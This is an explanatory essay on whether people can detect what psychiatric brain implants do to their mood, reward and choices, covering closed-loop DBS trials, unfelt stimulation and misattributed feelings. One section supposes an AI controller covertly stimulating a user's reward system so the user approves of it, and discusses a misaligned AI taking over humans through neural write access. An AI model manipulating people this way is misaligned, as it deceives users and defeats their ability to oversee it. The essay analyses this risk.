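# Can a person tell what a brain implant is doing to their mind? Detecting hidden control of reward, pleasure and judgement

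## What there is to verify, and the devices involved

A psychiatric brain implant is an electronic device that a surgeon places in or near the brain to treat a mental illness, usually by stimulating the tissue with small electric currents. Neurologists have used the technique for decades to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and research teams are now trying it against severe depression. Some of the newer implants carry software that reads brain activity and starts the current automatically, hundreds of times a day. Several of the places they stimulate belong to the reward system, the circuits that make things attractive and enjoyable. A person with such a device cannot directly observe what it is doing. Could they find out if it were steering their feelings or judgement towards some end other than their own good?

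*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman, known publicly as Sarah, whose depression began in childhood and persisted despite many drug combinations and electroconvulsive therapy. For ten days she had ten temporary electrodes in her brain and filled in 335 sets of mood ratings. Fast electrical activity in her amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, coincided with bad symptoms. Stimulation in and around the right ventral striatum, a central part of the reward system, relieved them on 11 of 13 trials. Surgeons then implanted a permanent device with one lead at each site. When the amygdala signal crosses a threshold, the device delivers six seconds of current to the striatal site, up to 300 times a day, or half an hour in total. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from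 33 to 14 in the first 12 days and to below 10, which counts as remission, some months later.

Sarah feels none of these bursts. The team found that one milliampere worked without her perceiving it, whereas two milliamperes, or a change of electrode contacts, made the stimulation noticeable and on some trials worsened the result. She does notice the relief, according to UCSF, the university hospital that treated her. During the mapping stage she told the researchers, "This is me, this is who I remember being." She told Science News that the bursts left her a little more energetic (*A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression*, 2021). Nothing suggests that her treatment went wrong or that anyone misled her. But her reports could all be truthful without her knowing when the device last fired or what it was responding to.

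Her statement that the implant helps her covers four questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Is the device acting now? This is a physical fact. A log of its output could settle it even if the person feels nothing.
- Did the device cause this feeling or this choice? Sarah has gone back to activities she used to love. The current may have fired forty times on a given morning and still not be the reason she went out to the garden.
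- Is the effect good for the person? Feeling better is part of the answer, but so are sleep, work, money, relationships and whatever else the person cares about.
- Whose goal does it serve? The software may follow the patient's aim, the doctor's or the manufacturer's, or it may follow a numerical target that nobody has compared with any of these.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A log entry proves that current flowed, but not that the current made Sarah laugh. Researchers could establish that the device lifts her mood by switching it on and off, and still not know whether the lifted mood is good for her. A device can also benefit a person while serving someone else's purpose, as a free sample does, and the difference shows only when that purpose conflicts with the person's own good.

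In Sarah's case the goal is unusually easy to state, because her clinicians set the threshold and the response to it. But they chose the amygdala signal by matching it to her own mood ratings. The automatic part of the treatment therefore depends on her impression of how she feels, which is also what one would want to check it against.

### How the devices reach the brain

Sarah's treatment is a form of deep brain stimulation (DBS). A surgeon passes thin leads through the skull to a region deep in the brain, and a battery-powered generator sends pulses down them, often more than a hundred a second. Usually, a doctor chooses the settings and the pulses run day and night. Sarah has closed-loop stimulation, which adjusts automatically to recorded brain activity or some other signal. The software that determines when and how to stimulate is called the controller. It can be as simple as her threshold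 rule or much more elaborate.

DBS can act on motivation as well as mood. *PERSONALIZED CLOSED-LOOP DBS FOR SEVERE TREATMENT-RESISTANT MAJOR DEPRESSION*, a set of slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues on their depression trial, lists the reward pathway, including the nucleus accumbens, among the established targets. The nucleus accumbens is a part of the ventral striatum closely tied to the pursuit of rewards. The review *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* covers a study of binge eating in which electrodes in the nucleus accumbens recorded a rise in slow activity (2 to 8 cycles a second) immediately before people lost control of their eating. A controller that stimulates when it detects that signal intervenes between the craving and the eating.

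A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is any system that connects brain activity to a computer. Some BCIs read, which means they pick up brain signals and decode what the person intends, while others write signals into the brain. Neuralink has announced two products, neither of which targets mood or reward. Telepathy, the best-known BCI product, reads. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* explains that it has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads in the motor cortex, which controls movement, so that people with paralysis can move a cursor by imagining the motion. Blindsight writes to the visual cortex. According to Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', ‘Blindsight’*, its pulses are meant to produce points of light that form a coarse image.

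Some methods need no surgery. Focused ultrasound sends sound waves through the skull from several directions so that they meet at a spot a few millimetres across. At high intensity the heat destroys tissue, which surgeons use to treat tremor. At low intensity the pressure changes how readily neurons fire, and small human studies have reported shifts in mood, although this evidence is much newer than the evidence for DBS. Temporal interference passes electric currents of slightly different frequencies between electrodes on the scalp, which produce a slow beat where they overlap deep in the brain. UA.News' *Chinese researchers report reduced symptoms in subclinical depression* summarises an experiment of November 2026 that aimed this beat at a circuit linking the prefrontal cortex to the ventral striatum. In healthy adults, stimulation at 10 cycles a second improved learning from rewards, and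 stimulation at 5 had no comparable effect. Among 69 people with mild depressive symptoms, those who had three days of the 10-cycle treatment improved more over the following week than those who had a sham version, which looks the same to the participant but delivers no stimulation. The result is modest and short-term, but it means that a device can reach a person's reward circuit without surgery.

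The devices that can change mood or motivation today are stimulators. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) has the strongest effect, and some methods that work from outside the skull have weaker effects. The implants that let paralysed people type only decode intentions.

### Trials and products in late 2026

None of the depression implants described here has yet passed a large controlled trial. Motif Neurotech, a company in Houston, announced in April 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first human study. The implant is about the size of a blueberry and sits in the skull bone, over a brain region that doctors already target in depression, without touching the brain. The study will run at up to eight hospitals, mainly to confirm that the device and the procedure are safe over 12 months. Popular Science reported that it will involve about ten people, who may wear a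 cap that powers and controls the implant for several sessions of 10 to 20 minutes a day. A person who has to put on a cap knows at least when stimulation is possible. The company's chief executive compares the goal to a continuous glucose monitor for diabetes, which suggests that the product will eventually measure as well as stimulate.

Popular Science also wrote that Motif's implant, if successful, would be the first BCI to treat clinical depression. This is true only on a narrow definition, because Sarah's device and a chip from the Californian start-up Inner Cosmos came earlier. A patient who had had that chip for a year told the Taipei Times (2024) that he had been nervous before the operation, and his depression scores had fallen over the previous six months.

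The most ambitious controller is in DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop DBS system that a team at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled on 24 November 2026. The team tests candidate sites in each patient with temporary electrodes, tracks symptoms from brain activity, and lets software adjust the settings. According to the university, as reported in ITHome's *浙江大学团队用脑机接口治疗难治性抑郁症*, the software predicts how the brain will respond, then works backwards from the desired response to the stimulation most likely to produce it. Exame's *Implante no cérebro para depressão severa tem resposta positiva em pacientes* (2026) reports that all six patients in the first trial saw their scores on the Hamilton depression scale fall by more than half, and that five reached 7 points or fewer, the definition of remission.

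The trial had no control group. For comparison, the team cites an international average for DBS in depression of about 54% response and 41% remission. Those results usually took one or two years, against one to eight weeks for DeepAxtiv. The strongest evidence that the current caused the improvement comes from one 30-year-old woman, whose symptoms changed markedly when the team switched stimulation off and eased when they switched it on again. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) points out that there is no sign she was blind to the switching. The company behind the system plans registration trials for 2027.

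Earlier trials justify the caution. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* cites an early unblinded study in which more than 80% of patients responded to DBS after six months, and two larger trials that stopped early because active stimulation did no better than the control. Better-controlled work is under way. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the final stage of the UCSF trial that Sarah joined, a blinded comparison of closed-loop and fixed intermittent stimulation in the same patients. UCSF has also opened a sister study, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*.

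The companies best known for reading the brain have said less about mood. Neuralink received FDA approval in November 2026 for a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. It had by then worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and the system being tested decodes intentions. McGill, in *2026 Annual Report*, a personal newsletter, says that the company's roadmap reaches 25,000 channels by 2028 for psychiatric and cognitive uses. A personal newsletter is weak evidence of Neuralink's plans, and a roadmap doesn't show that a device is close to ready. Commercial interest in mood is older, though. The head of another electrode company told Fortune (2020) that mood would be the "next big wave" for stimulation.

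Paradromics, a BCI company, argues in a post on its site that neural interfaces may track mental states objectively and in real time, replacing its field's current "reliance on subjective self-reports". It also looks forward to closed-loop systems that decode abnormal brain activity and regulate it. Better measurement would help patients whose moods are hard to describe, but it would also take the patient's account out of the loop, removing one of the few ways to discover that a system has the wrong target.

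The AI company OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, joining a first funding round of about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is also a co-founder of Merge, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports. Merge is still at the research stage and has named ultrasound among the methods it wants to use.

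### The worry about an agent inside the loop

Existing implants differ in who or what makes the decisions. Redian News' *How a ‘Brain Pacemaker’ Can Help Treat Depression* reports that Wu Xiaotian, a patient at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, can switch his own mood from despair to delight by pressing a button. In Shanghai Daily's *Brain-computer interface center treats patients with serious depression*, a trial participant with the same surname, apparently the same man, says his doctors adjust the power remotely according to how he feels. Sarah's device follows a rule that her doctors fixed in advance. DeepAxtiv's software searches for settings that will produce a chosen brain response. An internal agent would go one step further, as a controller that pursues a goal and chooses its own actions on a person's brain without approval of each one. With every step, the person and the doctor know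 less about why a given burst occurred, and it is harder to tell from outside whose goal it serves.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous essayist niplav examines the proposal that humans should "merge" with AI systems to keep the AI under control, and objects that write access to the nervous system would make it easier for a badly aligned AI to take over the human. Restricting the AI to a few bits of information and a few brain regions might not be enough, niplav argues, because people evolved some defences against manipulation through speech but have no such history with interference at the level of neurons. Read-only access would remove the danger of takeover, although the AI could still learn a good deal about human psychology.

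The forum post *The Borg are coming* emphasizes the role of the people who design and install the implant. They decide where it reads and writes and under what conditions, so the same technology could support a voluntary merger or produce people who cannot think forbidden thoughts.

Both are arguments from general principles, and niplav disclaims expertise in neuroscience and AI alignment. The most dramatic outcomes they describe would need far finer control than any present implant has. Sarah's device can do only one thing, at one site, for six seconds at a time, so it could not insert a belief or forbid a thought. Control through reward is more plausible, and so a more serious worry, because it may need very little bandwidth. A controller that could only make moments of its choosing slightly more rewarding might still shift what a person goes back to.

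There is no documented case of an AI system covertly controlling a person's reward system through an implant, though it remains a possibility. The nearest products each have only part of what this would require. Neuralink is testing a link to the AI agent Grok, which carries out computer tasks when the user thinks a set phrase, but the agent acts on the computer and the implant only reads brain activity. DeepAxtiv's software acts on the brain, but to reach a clinical target that its doctors chose. Nobody has announced a product in which a general-purpose agent decides when to stimulate a person's reward system.

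### How much a report is worth

If such a device did exist, its user might well say that it was helping. How much weight that statement deserves depends on how likely the user would be to make it if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this weight by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

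For example, in one controlled trial in the slides by Krystal and colleagues, 29 patients had electrodes in the same general region as Sarah's stimulating lead. Some received current and others received a sham. Of those who received real stimulation, 20% improved enough to count as responders, compared with 14% of those who did not. Suppose a patient in this trial responded, and we initially thought she was equally likely to be in either group. The ratio of the response rates is 0.20 divided by 0.14, or about 1.4, so the chance that her device was on rises from 50% to a little under 60%. Her recovery is real and matters a great deal to her, but it is weak evidence that the device was on. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, so the true ratio could be 1.

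The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. Sarah reported relief within days of her device being switched on, after years without any, and this is some evidence against the idea that the device does nothing. A hypothetical controller might instead stimulate the reward system so that its user will approve of it. If 90% of people with an honest, effective device would say that it helps them, and 99% of people with the manipulative one would say the same, the ratio in favour of honesty is 0.9 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91. A favourable report would then be slight evidence against honesty. Asking again the next day would not help, because the controller would influence the second answer too.

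## Whether people can feel their brain being stimulated

Sarah's device can fire 300 times a day without her feeling it, partly because brain tissue lacks the receptors that turn pressure, heat and injury into nerve signals in the skin. This is also why surgeons can operate on the brain of someone who is awake. The human body has no organ for sensing electric current either. A shock to the finger hurts because the current excites the nerves for touch and pain. Inside the brain, current excites whatever neurons are nearby, and the person notices only if those neurons produce an effect they can feel, such as a twitch, a tingling hand, a smell or a wave of anxiety.

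Even then, the sensation seems to come from somewhere other than the brain. *Detection of Optogenetic Stimulation in Somatosensory Cortex by Non-Human Primates* describes an optogenetic experiment on two macaques, in which researchers made neurons sensitive to light and then excited them with light instead of electric current. The neurons were in the part of the cortex that registers touch on the hand. When the light came on, the monkeys unexpectedly brought the hand up to their face to examine it, rubbed the fingers or shook it. They seem to have felt something happening to the hand. People can also mistake the source of such an effect, and sometimes invent an explanation for it.

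### Silent sites

Most of what neurologists know about how brain stimulation feels comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons place electrodes in these patients' brains to find out where the seizures start. Before anyone removes tissue, a doctor sends a second or two of current through one pair of contacts after another and asks whether the patient notices any change. A site is responsive if the patient reports an effect, and silent if the patient reports nothing even at the highest safe current.

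Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, pooled 18 years of such sessions at Stanford, covering 660 sites in 63 patients. The sites were in the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, areas on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres that contribute to emotion, motivation and the sense of one's own body. Stimulation produced a simple sensation or movement in some part of the body at about 16% of sites, and a more complex experience at another 13%. Some patients felt that they were floating. Others had a sense of foreboding, with changes in the chest and heartbeat, but also felt able to face whatever was coming. Dizziness, blurred vision and a few unclassifiable reports bring the total to about 36%. Stimulation at the remaining sites, nearly two thirds, had no reported effect.

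The share of responsive sites varied greatly between brain networks, which are sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together. In the action mode network, which prepares the body to act, 68% of sites were responsive, compared with 9% in the default mode network, which is active during memory and inward thought. The strength of the current did not explain the difference, and some unresponsive sites were within five millimetres of responsive ones.

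To find out why only some sites produced sensations, Lyu and colleagues sent single pulses into each site in 28 of the patients and recorded where in the brain a response appeared. Sites that produced sensations had stronger connections with the posterior insula, a region that registers the state of the body, than neighbouring silent sites had. The silent sites lacked this link, but their connections with the front of the insula were at least as strong. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether cutting the connection would stop a site from producing sensations. It suggests that current can excite neurons equally well at two neighbouring points, but that the person feels something only if the activity spreads to the right place.

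Other surveys also find many silent sites, although the proportion varies. *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (2026), which covers 234 patients, found no response at 613 of 1,141 sites, or 54%. The best map of the whole cortex is older. Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, collected ten years of results from 67 Stanford patients and found that 37% of 1,537 sites were responsive:

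| Network | Main role | Sites tested | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | movement and touch | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | sight | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | picking out what matters | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | planning and control | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | emotion and value | 195 | 24% |
| Default | memory and inward thought | 419 | 21% |

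People notice stimulation most often in the brain regions that most directly handle sensation and movement. In the limbic network, they noticed nothing at three quarters of the sites. This network is the most relevant to hidden control because it includes the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps determine how much a person values something. The map covers only the cortex, so it gives no rate for the ventral striatum, where Sarah's stimulating lead is.

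Doctors tested the silent sites with up to 6.5 milliamperes on average, while the responsive sites began to produce effects at an average of 4.7, so weak current does not explain why the silent sites produced none. Sarah's device uses 1 milliampere. Electrodes and pulse lengths differ too much for an exact comparison, but these surveys probably overstate how often a person would notice a treatment, because doctors raised the current until the patient noticed something or they reached the limit.

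### False reports and missed effects

Doctors use sham trials, in which no current is delivered, to measure how often patients report an effect anyway. Fox and colleagues recorded 11 false reports in 116 sham trials, five of them from one patient. *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2020) examined the problem separately and counted 11 in 159, or 7%. Many of these were probably lingering effects of real stimulation. Two patients smelled something during a real trial and still smelled it during the sham that followed. Another reported an urge to urinate, which may well have been genuine.

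Lyu and colleagues give a much lower figure, 3 of 1,837 trials. Their paper doesn't make clear whether all 1,837 were shams or some involved real stimulation, so the figure can't safely be treated as a false-report rate. False reports are uncommon in all three counts.

Fox and Parvizi conclude from their own count that patients are highly reliable about whether stimulation is changing their experience. The shams are good evidence that a patient who reports an effect is usually right, but they can't show how often patients miss one, because a sham has no effect to miss. Misses are harder to find in the newer Stanford work because Lyu and colleagues accepted a report only if the effect came back when they repeated the stimulation and grew stronger with more current. This removes a lot of noise, but it would also remove a faint sensation that the patient noticed one time in three.

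A site could also be silent because stimulating it changed nothing in the patient's mind. This may be the right explanation for many of the cingulate sites, as the doctors asked about experience and measured little else. It is less convincing as a general rule. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, found that 87% of sites at the front tip of the insula were silent, even though they received as much current as the responsive sites nearby. The same region became very active when people had to spot a rare image and hold back a mouse click, and it strongly influenced the rest of the insula. So the tissue was working and well connected, although this does not prove that stimulating it altered anyone's thinking.

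There is some evidence that stimulating the default network can alter thinking. *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* reports that ordinary mapping of such areas had shown no effect, possibly because the patients had no suitable task to do. When patients had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, stimulation at some sites changed their performance. The study was small and covered only the left hemisphere. Still, doctors can evidently class a site as silent because they asked about changes while the patient was lying still with nothing to do.

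### Better memory from current that nobody reported

The clearest cases of an unfelt effect come from stimulating the amygdala, which helps to make emotional events memorable. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the amygdala enhances declarative memory in humans* (Inman, Manns and colleagues, 2018), 14 patients with epilepsy looked at pictures of ordinary objects. After a random half of the pictures, the amygdala received one second of current at half a milliampere. The patients recognised these pictures no better than the others in an immediate test, but more reliably the next day. The patient who gained most had such a poor memory that she routinely failed to recognise doctors she had met several times.

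None of the patients reported an emotion. After the memory test, each had 20 more trials, ten with current and ten without, in random order. The researchers asked each time, "Did you feel any stimulation?" All 14 patients said no every time.

Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, repeated the experiment with eight patients and two kinds of picture. In each session, a patient saw 80 objects and 80 outdoor scenes for three seconds each. Immediately after a random half of each kind, the patient received one second of current, at one milliampere in most sessions and half a milliampere in three. About 22 hours later, the patient viewed the original 160 pictures mixed with 160 new ones and judged which were old. Some patients did this more than once, with new pictures and a different stimulation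 site, for a total of 14 sessions.

Stimulation improved memory for the objects (p < 0.0001) but not for the scenes (p = 0.60). It is less certain that the effect differs between objects and scenes, because the standard test of that difference was not significant and only a second, more direct comparison was. This uncertainty matters for theories of memory, but the question of detection requires only that the current changed what people remembered. The improvement for objects closely matches the earlier one, and a larger sample in *Modulating declarative memory with direct human amygdala stimulation* showed it again, with a smaller effect relative to the variation between people.

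Again, no patient reported an emotional response during the 80 stimulated trials. The detection test again had ten real and ten sham trials, but with a broader question, "Did you feel anything?" This time a few people said yes, though as a group they could not reliably tell current from no current (t(11) = 1.24, p = 0.24). In another experiment, people who received ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens also noticed no difference between the sessions.

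### How d′ measures detection

Researchers use two rates to measure how well a person detects stimulation. The hit rate is the share of real trials on which the person says yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sham trials on which they say yes. Both are needed because a person who says yes every time will have a perfect hit rate. A measure called d-prime (d′) combines the two.

The theory behind d′ assumes that each trial gives the person some amount of inner evidence, which varies at random along a bell curve. Real stimulation moves the whole curve upwards. The person says yes whenever the evidence passes a private threshold, which is low in some people and high in others. d′ is the distance between the sham curve and the real curve, in standard deviations:

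d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A cautious person has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so both z values fall, but in theory the difference between them, d′, stays the same. A d′ of zero means the person is performing at chance.

The participant who best detected stimulation in the experiment by Wahlstrom and colleagues said yes on three of the ten real trials and one of the ten sham trials. Since z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, the uncorrected formula gives a d′ of 0.76, but the paper reports 0.62. The reported value matches the result after a log-linear correction, a common adjustment for small samples that adds 0.5 to each count of yeses and 1 to each number of trials. The hit rate becomes 3.5/11, or 0.318, and the false-alarm rate 1.5/11, or 0.136.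 Their z values are −0.473 and −1.097, which gives a d′ of 0.62. An earlier poster on the project (Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*) names the log-linear correction for its memory scores. Some correction is needed because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, and a person who never says yes has a rate of 0.

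A d′ of 0.62 is low. Someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the 2018 experiment, stimulation raised the average d′ for recognising pictures from 1.37 to 1.60. For a person with no bias towards answering "old" or "new", that means going from about 75% correct to 79%. The researchers could detect the improvement because they had pictures without stimulation to compare with. A patient who got three or four more pictures in a hundred right would have no reason to suspect that stimulation had helped.

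### What twenty trials can rule out

The result t(11) = 1.24 has 11 degrees of freedom, so the test used twelve values of d′. The paper describes these as one per patient, but this cannot be right because there were only eight patients. The poster shows 14 detection scores at a stage when the project had nine patients and 16 sessions, so the data points are almost certainly sessions, with some patients counted more than once. Two scores from the same person are likely to be similar, which an ordinary t-test ignores, so the twelve values are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be.

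The result is also compatible with some real ability to detect stimulation, so the test's failure to find detection does not show that there was none. The t value, which is the average d′ divided by its standard error, is positive, so the average was above zero, in the direction of detection. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from below zero to nearly three times the observed value.

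Twenty trials give very little evidence either way about whether a single person can feel the stimulation. Wahlstrom and colleagues write that their best-scoring patient "appears to reliably detect the stimulation". But a patient who felt nothing and said yes four times at random would have a 29% chance of saying it on at least three real trials, so a score like this is unsurprising among a dozen sessions. A patient who really did notice 30% of the bursts, with 10% false alarms, would reach the usual 5% level of significance (on a one-sided exact test) in only about one run of 20 trials in seven. Having a four in five chance of confirming that ability would take roughly 60 real and 60 sham trials.

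The unanimous "no" answers from 2018 are ambiguous in another way. With no hits and no false alarms, the corrected d′ is zero. This is the expected result if people felt nothing, but they could also have given the same answers if they had a faint sense of something and said yes only when they were sure.

If the best detector's rates were accurate, a report of feeling something would have a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.10, or 3, and would raise the chance that the current was on from 50% to 75%. A report of feeling nothing would have a ratio of 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, and would lower the chance from 50% to only 44%. A weak detector's report of feeling something is therefore moderate evidence of stimulation, while a report of feeling nothing does little to rule it out.

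Combining many bursts could in principle make weak detection reliable. If the errors on separate trials are independent, d′ grows with the square root of the number of trials, so 25 bursts would raise it from 0.62 to 3.1, which is close to certainty. This would help someone who only wanted to know whether a device had been running at all. But the patients in these experiments knew exactly when to pay attention, while a person at home does not know when a burst might have come and has no sham trials from which to learn what no stimulation feels like.

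### Whether training would help

The patients also had no practice, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Monkeys given practice and feedback do much better. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), Arash Afraz's group trained two monkeys to report a brief optogenetic pulse in a region that helps to recognise objects. On every trial, the picture the monkey was looking at changed for 150 milliseconds, so the monkey could not succeed by reporting a change on the screen. On half of the trials, a light excited the neurons during that change. Monkeys learn this task easily, according to the paper.

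In *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity*, a monkey that had already learned to report faint spots of light could report stimulation of its visual cortex on the first day of testing. Its d′ averaged about 1.3, twice that of the best human detector in the amygdala experiment. The comparison is loose because the visual cortex is one of the easiest places to notice stimulation.

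Dona Murphey and John Maunsell trained monkeys to report electrical stimulation in several visual areas, including ones well beyond the first stages of visual processing. *Multi-area recordings and optogenetics in the awake, behaving marmoset* notes that animals can need extended training to detect stimulation outside the primary sensory areas. In that study, light pulses in a higher visual area did not reliably change where an untrained marmoset looked, but the same pulses had a clear effect when they coincided with a faint image. Stimulation that goes unreported by itself may still influence the response to something real.

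The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015) also describes detection experiments on the visual cortex in people. The amygdala experiments did not test whether a person could learn to detect current at a site where they feel nothing at first. A method used with monkeys could be adapted to test this. In *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* (2018), monkeys learned to choose which of two short intervals, each marked by a tone, contained a visual stimulus, and got juice when they were right. A patient could instead choose which interval contained current. They would have to choose even when unsure, so a faint sensation could affect their answers even if they would normally be too cautious to report it. Someone with a d′ of 0.62 would pick the right interval about 67% of the time, and a hundred trials would usually be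 enough to tell that from guessing. Repeating the test over several days, with feedback, would show whether practice helped.

Practice can only help if the current changes something in the person's experience. The monkeys in the experiments by Afraz's group appear to have used visual events that the stimulation caused. A burst of current in the amygdala that strengthens a memory may cause no comparable experience at the time, and then the person would have nothing to learn to recognize. A small lift in mood is a more promising cue, but moods also rise and fall without stimulation, so the person would have to learn to tell which lifts came from the device. Fox and Parvizi cite a study of weak current applied through the scalp in which people reported fatigue, anxiety and changes of mood during sham stimulation as well.

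The wearer would also need feedback from someone who knows when the current flowed. If the suspected controller supplied that feedback, it could train the wearer to recognise some bursts and overlook others. A skill learned at one site and one current might not work after the settings change, and a self-adjusting device can change them at any time.

Training to detect stimulation may also weaken normal perception. The review describes work by Ni and Maunsell in which monkeys learned to detect stimulation of the primary visual cortex and became worse at detecting real images. Retraining with images reversed this loss. It is unknown whether a person who learned to notice stimulation of a reward site would become less sensitive to ordinary pleasures.

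## Mistakes about where a feeling, choice or act came from

Someone who notices a change in how they feel or act still has to work out the cause, and an electrode is rarely the most obvious explanation. *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) describes AK, a 16-year-old girl with severe epilepsy. Before operating, her surgeons applied current to 85 sites on her brain. She began to smile when they stimulated a few of these, all within an area the size of a postage stamp near the top of the left frontal lobe. More current made her giggle and then laugh raucously, according to Singh (1999), in *The secrets of mirth control*. Each time, Itzhak Fried asked her what was funny, and she named whatever she was looking at. When it was the medical team, she told them, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

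AK was right that she was amused, and the doctors may have seemed funny to her at that moment, but she was wrong about the cause. She settled on another explanation even though she knew the doctors were stimulating her brain.

Her case is only one example, and stimulation can cause laughter without amusement. In *Mirth and laughter elicited by electrical stimulation*, current in the front part of the cingulate cortex made ten patients laugh, but only half of them showed clear mirth. Someone who laughs without finding anything funny probably has a better chance of noticing something odd.

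### Evoked movements and intentions

José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, put electrodes into the brains of about 25 people in the two decades after 1952. Horgan (2005), in *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips*, describes two patients who reacted in opposite ways to movements caused by the stimulation. One clenched his fist even when he tried not to, and said, "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." The other turned his head from side to side and insisted that he was doing it on purpose, saying, "I am looking for my slippers."

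Delgado repeated this second test six times over two days, and each time the man gave a sensible reason for moving, such as a noise or feeling restless. Delgado admitted that he could not tell whether the man was justifying a movement the current had caused, or whether the current had made him see or hear something that he then turned to look for. In the second case, the man's explanation would have been partly true.

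The first patient could tell that something was working against him because he was trying to keep his hand open. The second was not trying to keep his head still, and his movement looked like something people do anyway. Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* describes animals whose evoked behaviour adapted to their surroundings. Stimulation at one site made a cat lick, and if the cat was awake it looked for something to lick, such as food or the experimenter's hand. Another cat turned its head when stimulated, and if Delgado put a book in the way, it raised its head over the book and finished the turn. A stimulated rooster was only restless when alone but attacked other birds when it had company. When an evoked act fits the situation this well, the situation can plausibly explain it too.

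Stimulation can also produce the intention to act. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues tested seven patients during awake brain surgery. Current in the lower part of the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it made them want to move their lips and talk. With more current, they believed they had moved, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. "My hand, my hand moved," exclaimed a 42-year-old man quoted by Discover.

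Stimulation of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, had the reverse effect. The patients moved but firmly denied having moved. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes a man who bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked if he had felt anything, he said no.

The patients with parietal stimulation spoke of "will", "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting, but an evoked impulse can also feel quite different. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, placed electrodes in 13 patients over another area that prepares movements. Stimulation there could produce an urge to move, which Yong describes as irrepressible and seemingly beyond the patient's will. A person would surely be quicker to suspect a device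 behind a compulsion than behind a wish. Even so, people need not believe that a desire is their own just because it feels that way. If the surgeons had asked patients on the operating table where the desire to lick their lips came from, the patients might well have said that the surgeons had caused it.

People can also fail to notice that current has stopped them from acting. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020), 12 patients manipulated a handle with the right hand during surgery. Eight of them reported continuously, saying "OK" while the hand was working normally and "stop" if they had any difficulty. Current in the cortical area for touch stopped the hand, and these patients noticed every time. Current in the premotor cortex also stopped the hand, but on eight of nine trials the patients kept saying "OK".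 The other four patients answered just after the current ended, and on all four trials they said they had performed the task correctly.

Fornia and colleagues suggest that the premotor cortex compares the movement a person intends with the one that happens. If stimulation disrupts this comparison, the person is left with the intention and mistakes it for the act. The study had few trials and no sham stimulation, but some patients did notice when their hands stopped, so people in this situation don't simply say "OK" out of habit. The same current can interfere with an action and with awareness of the interference, which is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on self-observation.

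### An experiment on free choice that did not replicate

None of these patients was choosing between options. Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1992), in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, tested whether stimulation could bias a free choice. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil near the scalp produces a magnetic pulse that excites the cortex beneath it. When healthy volunteers heard the coil click as it discharged, they had to decide which index finger to lift.

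When the pulse went to the motor area, the volunteers more often chose the hand on the opposite side of the body, which that area controls. The effect appeared mainly when they responded in under 200 milliseconds. Pulses to the prefrontal cortex or away from the head had no such effect. The volunteers did not know that their choices were biased. Brasil-Neto and colleagues concluded that an outside influence can affect how a person prepares a movement without disturbing their sense of having willed the movement.

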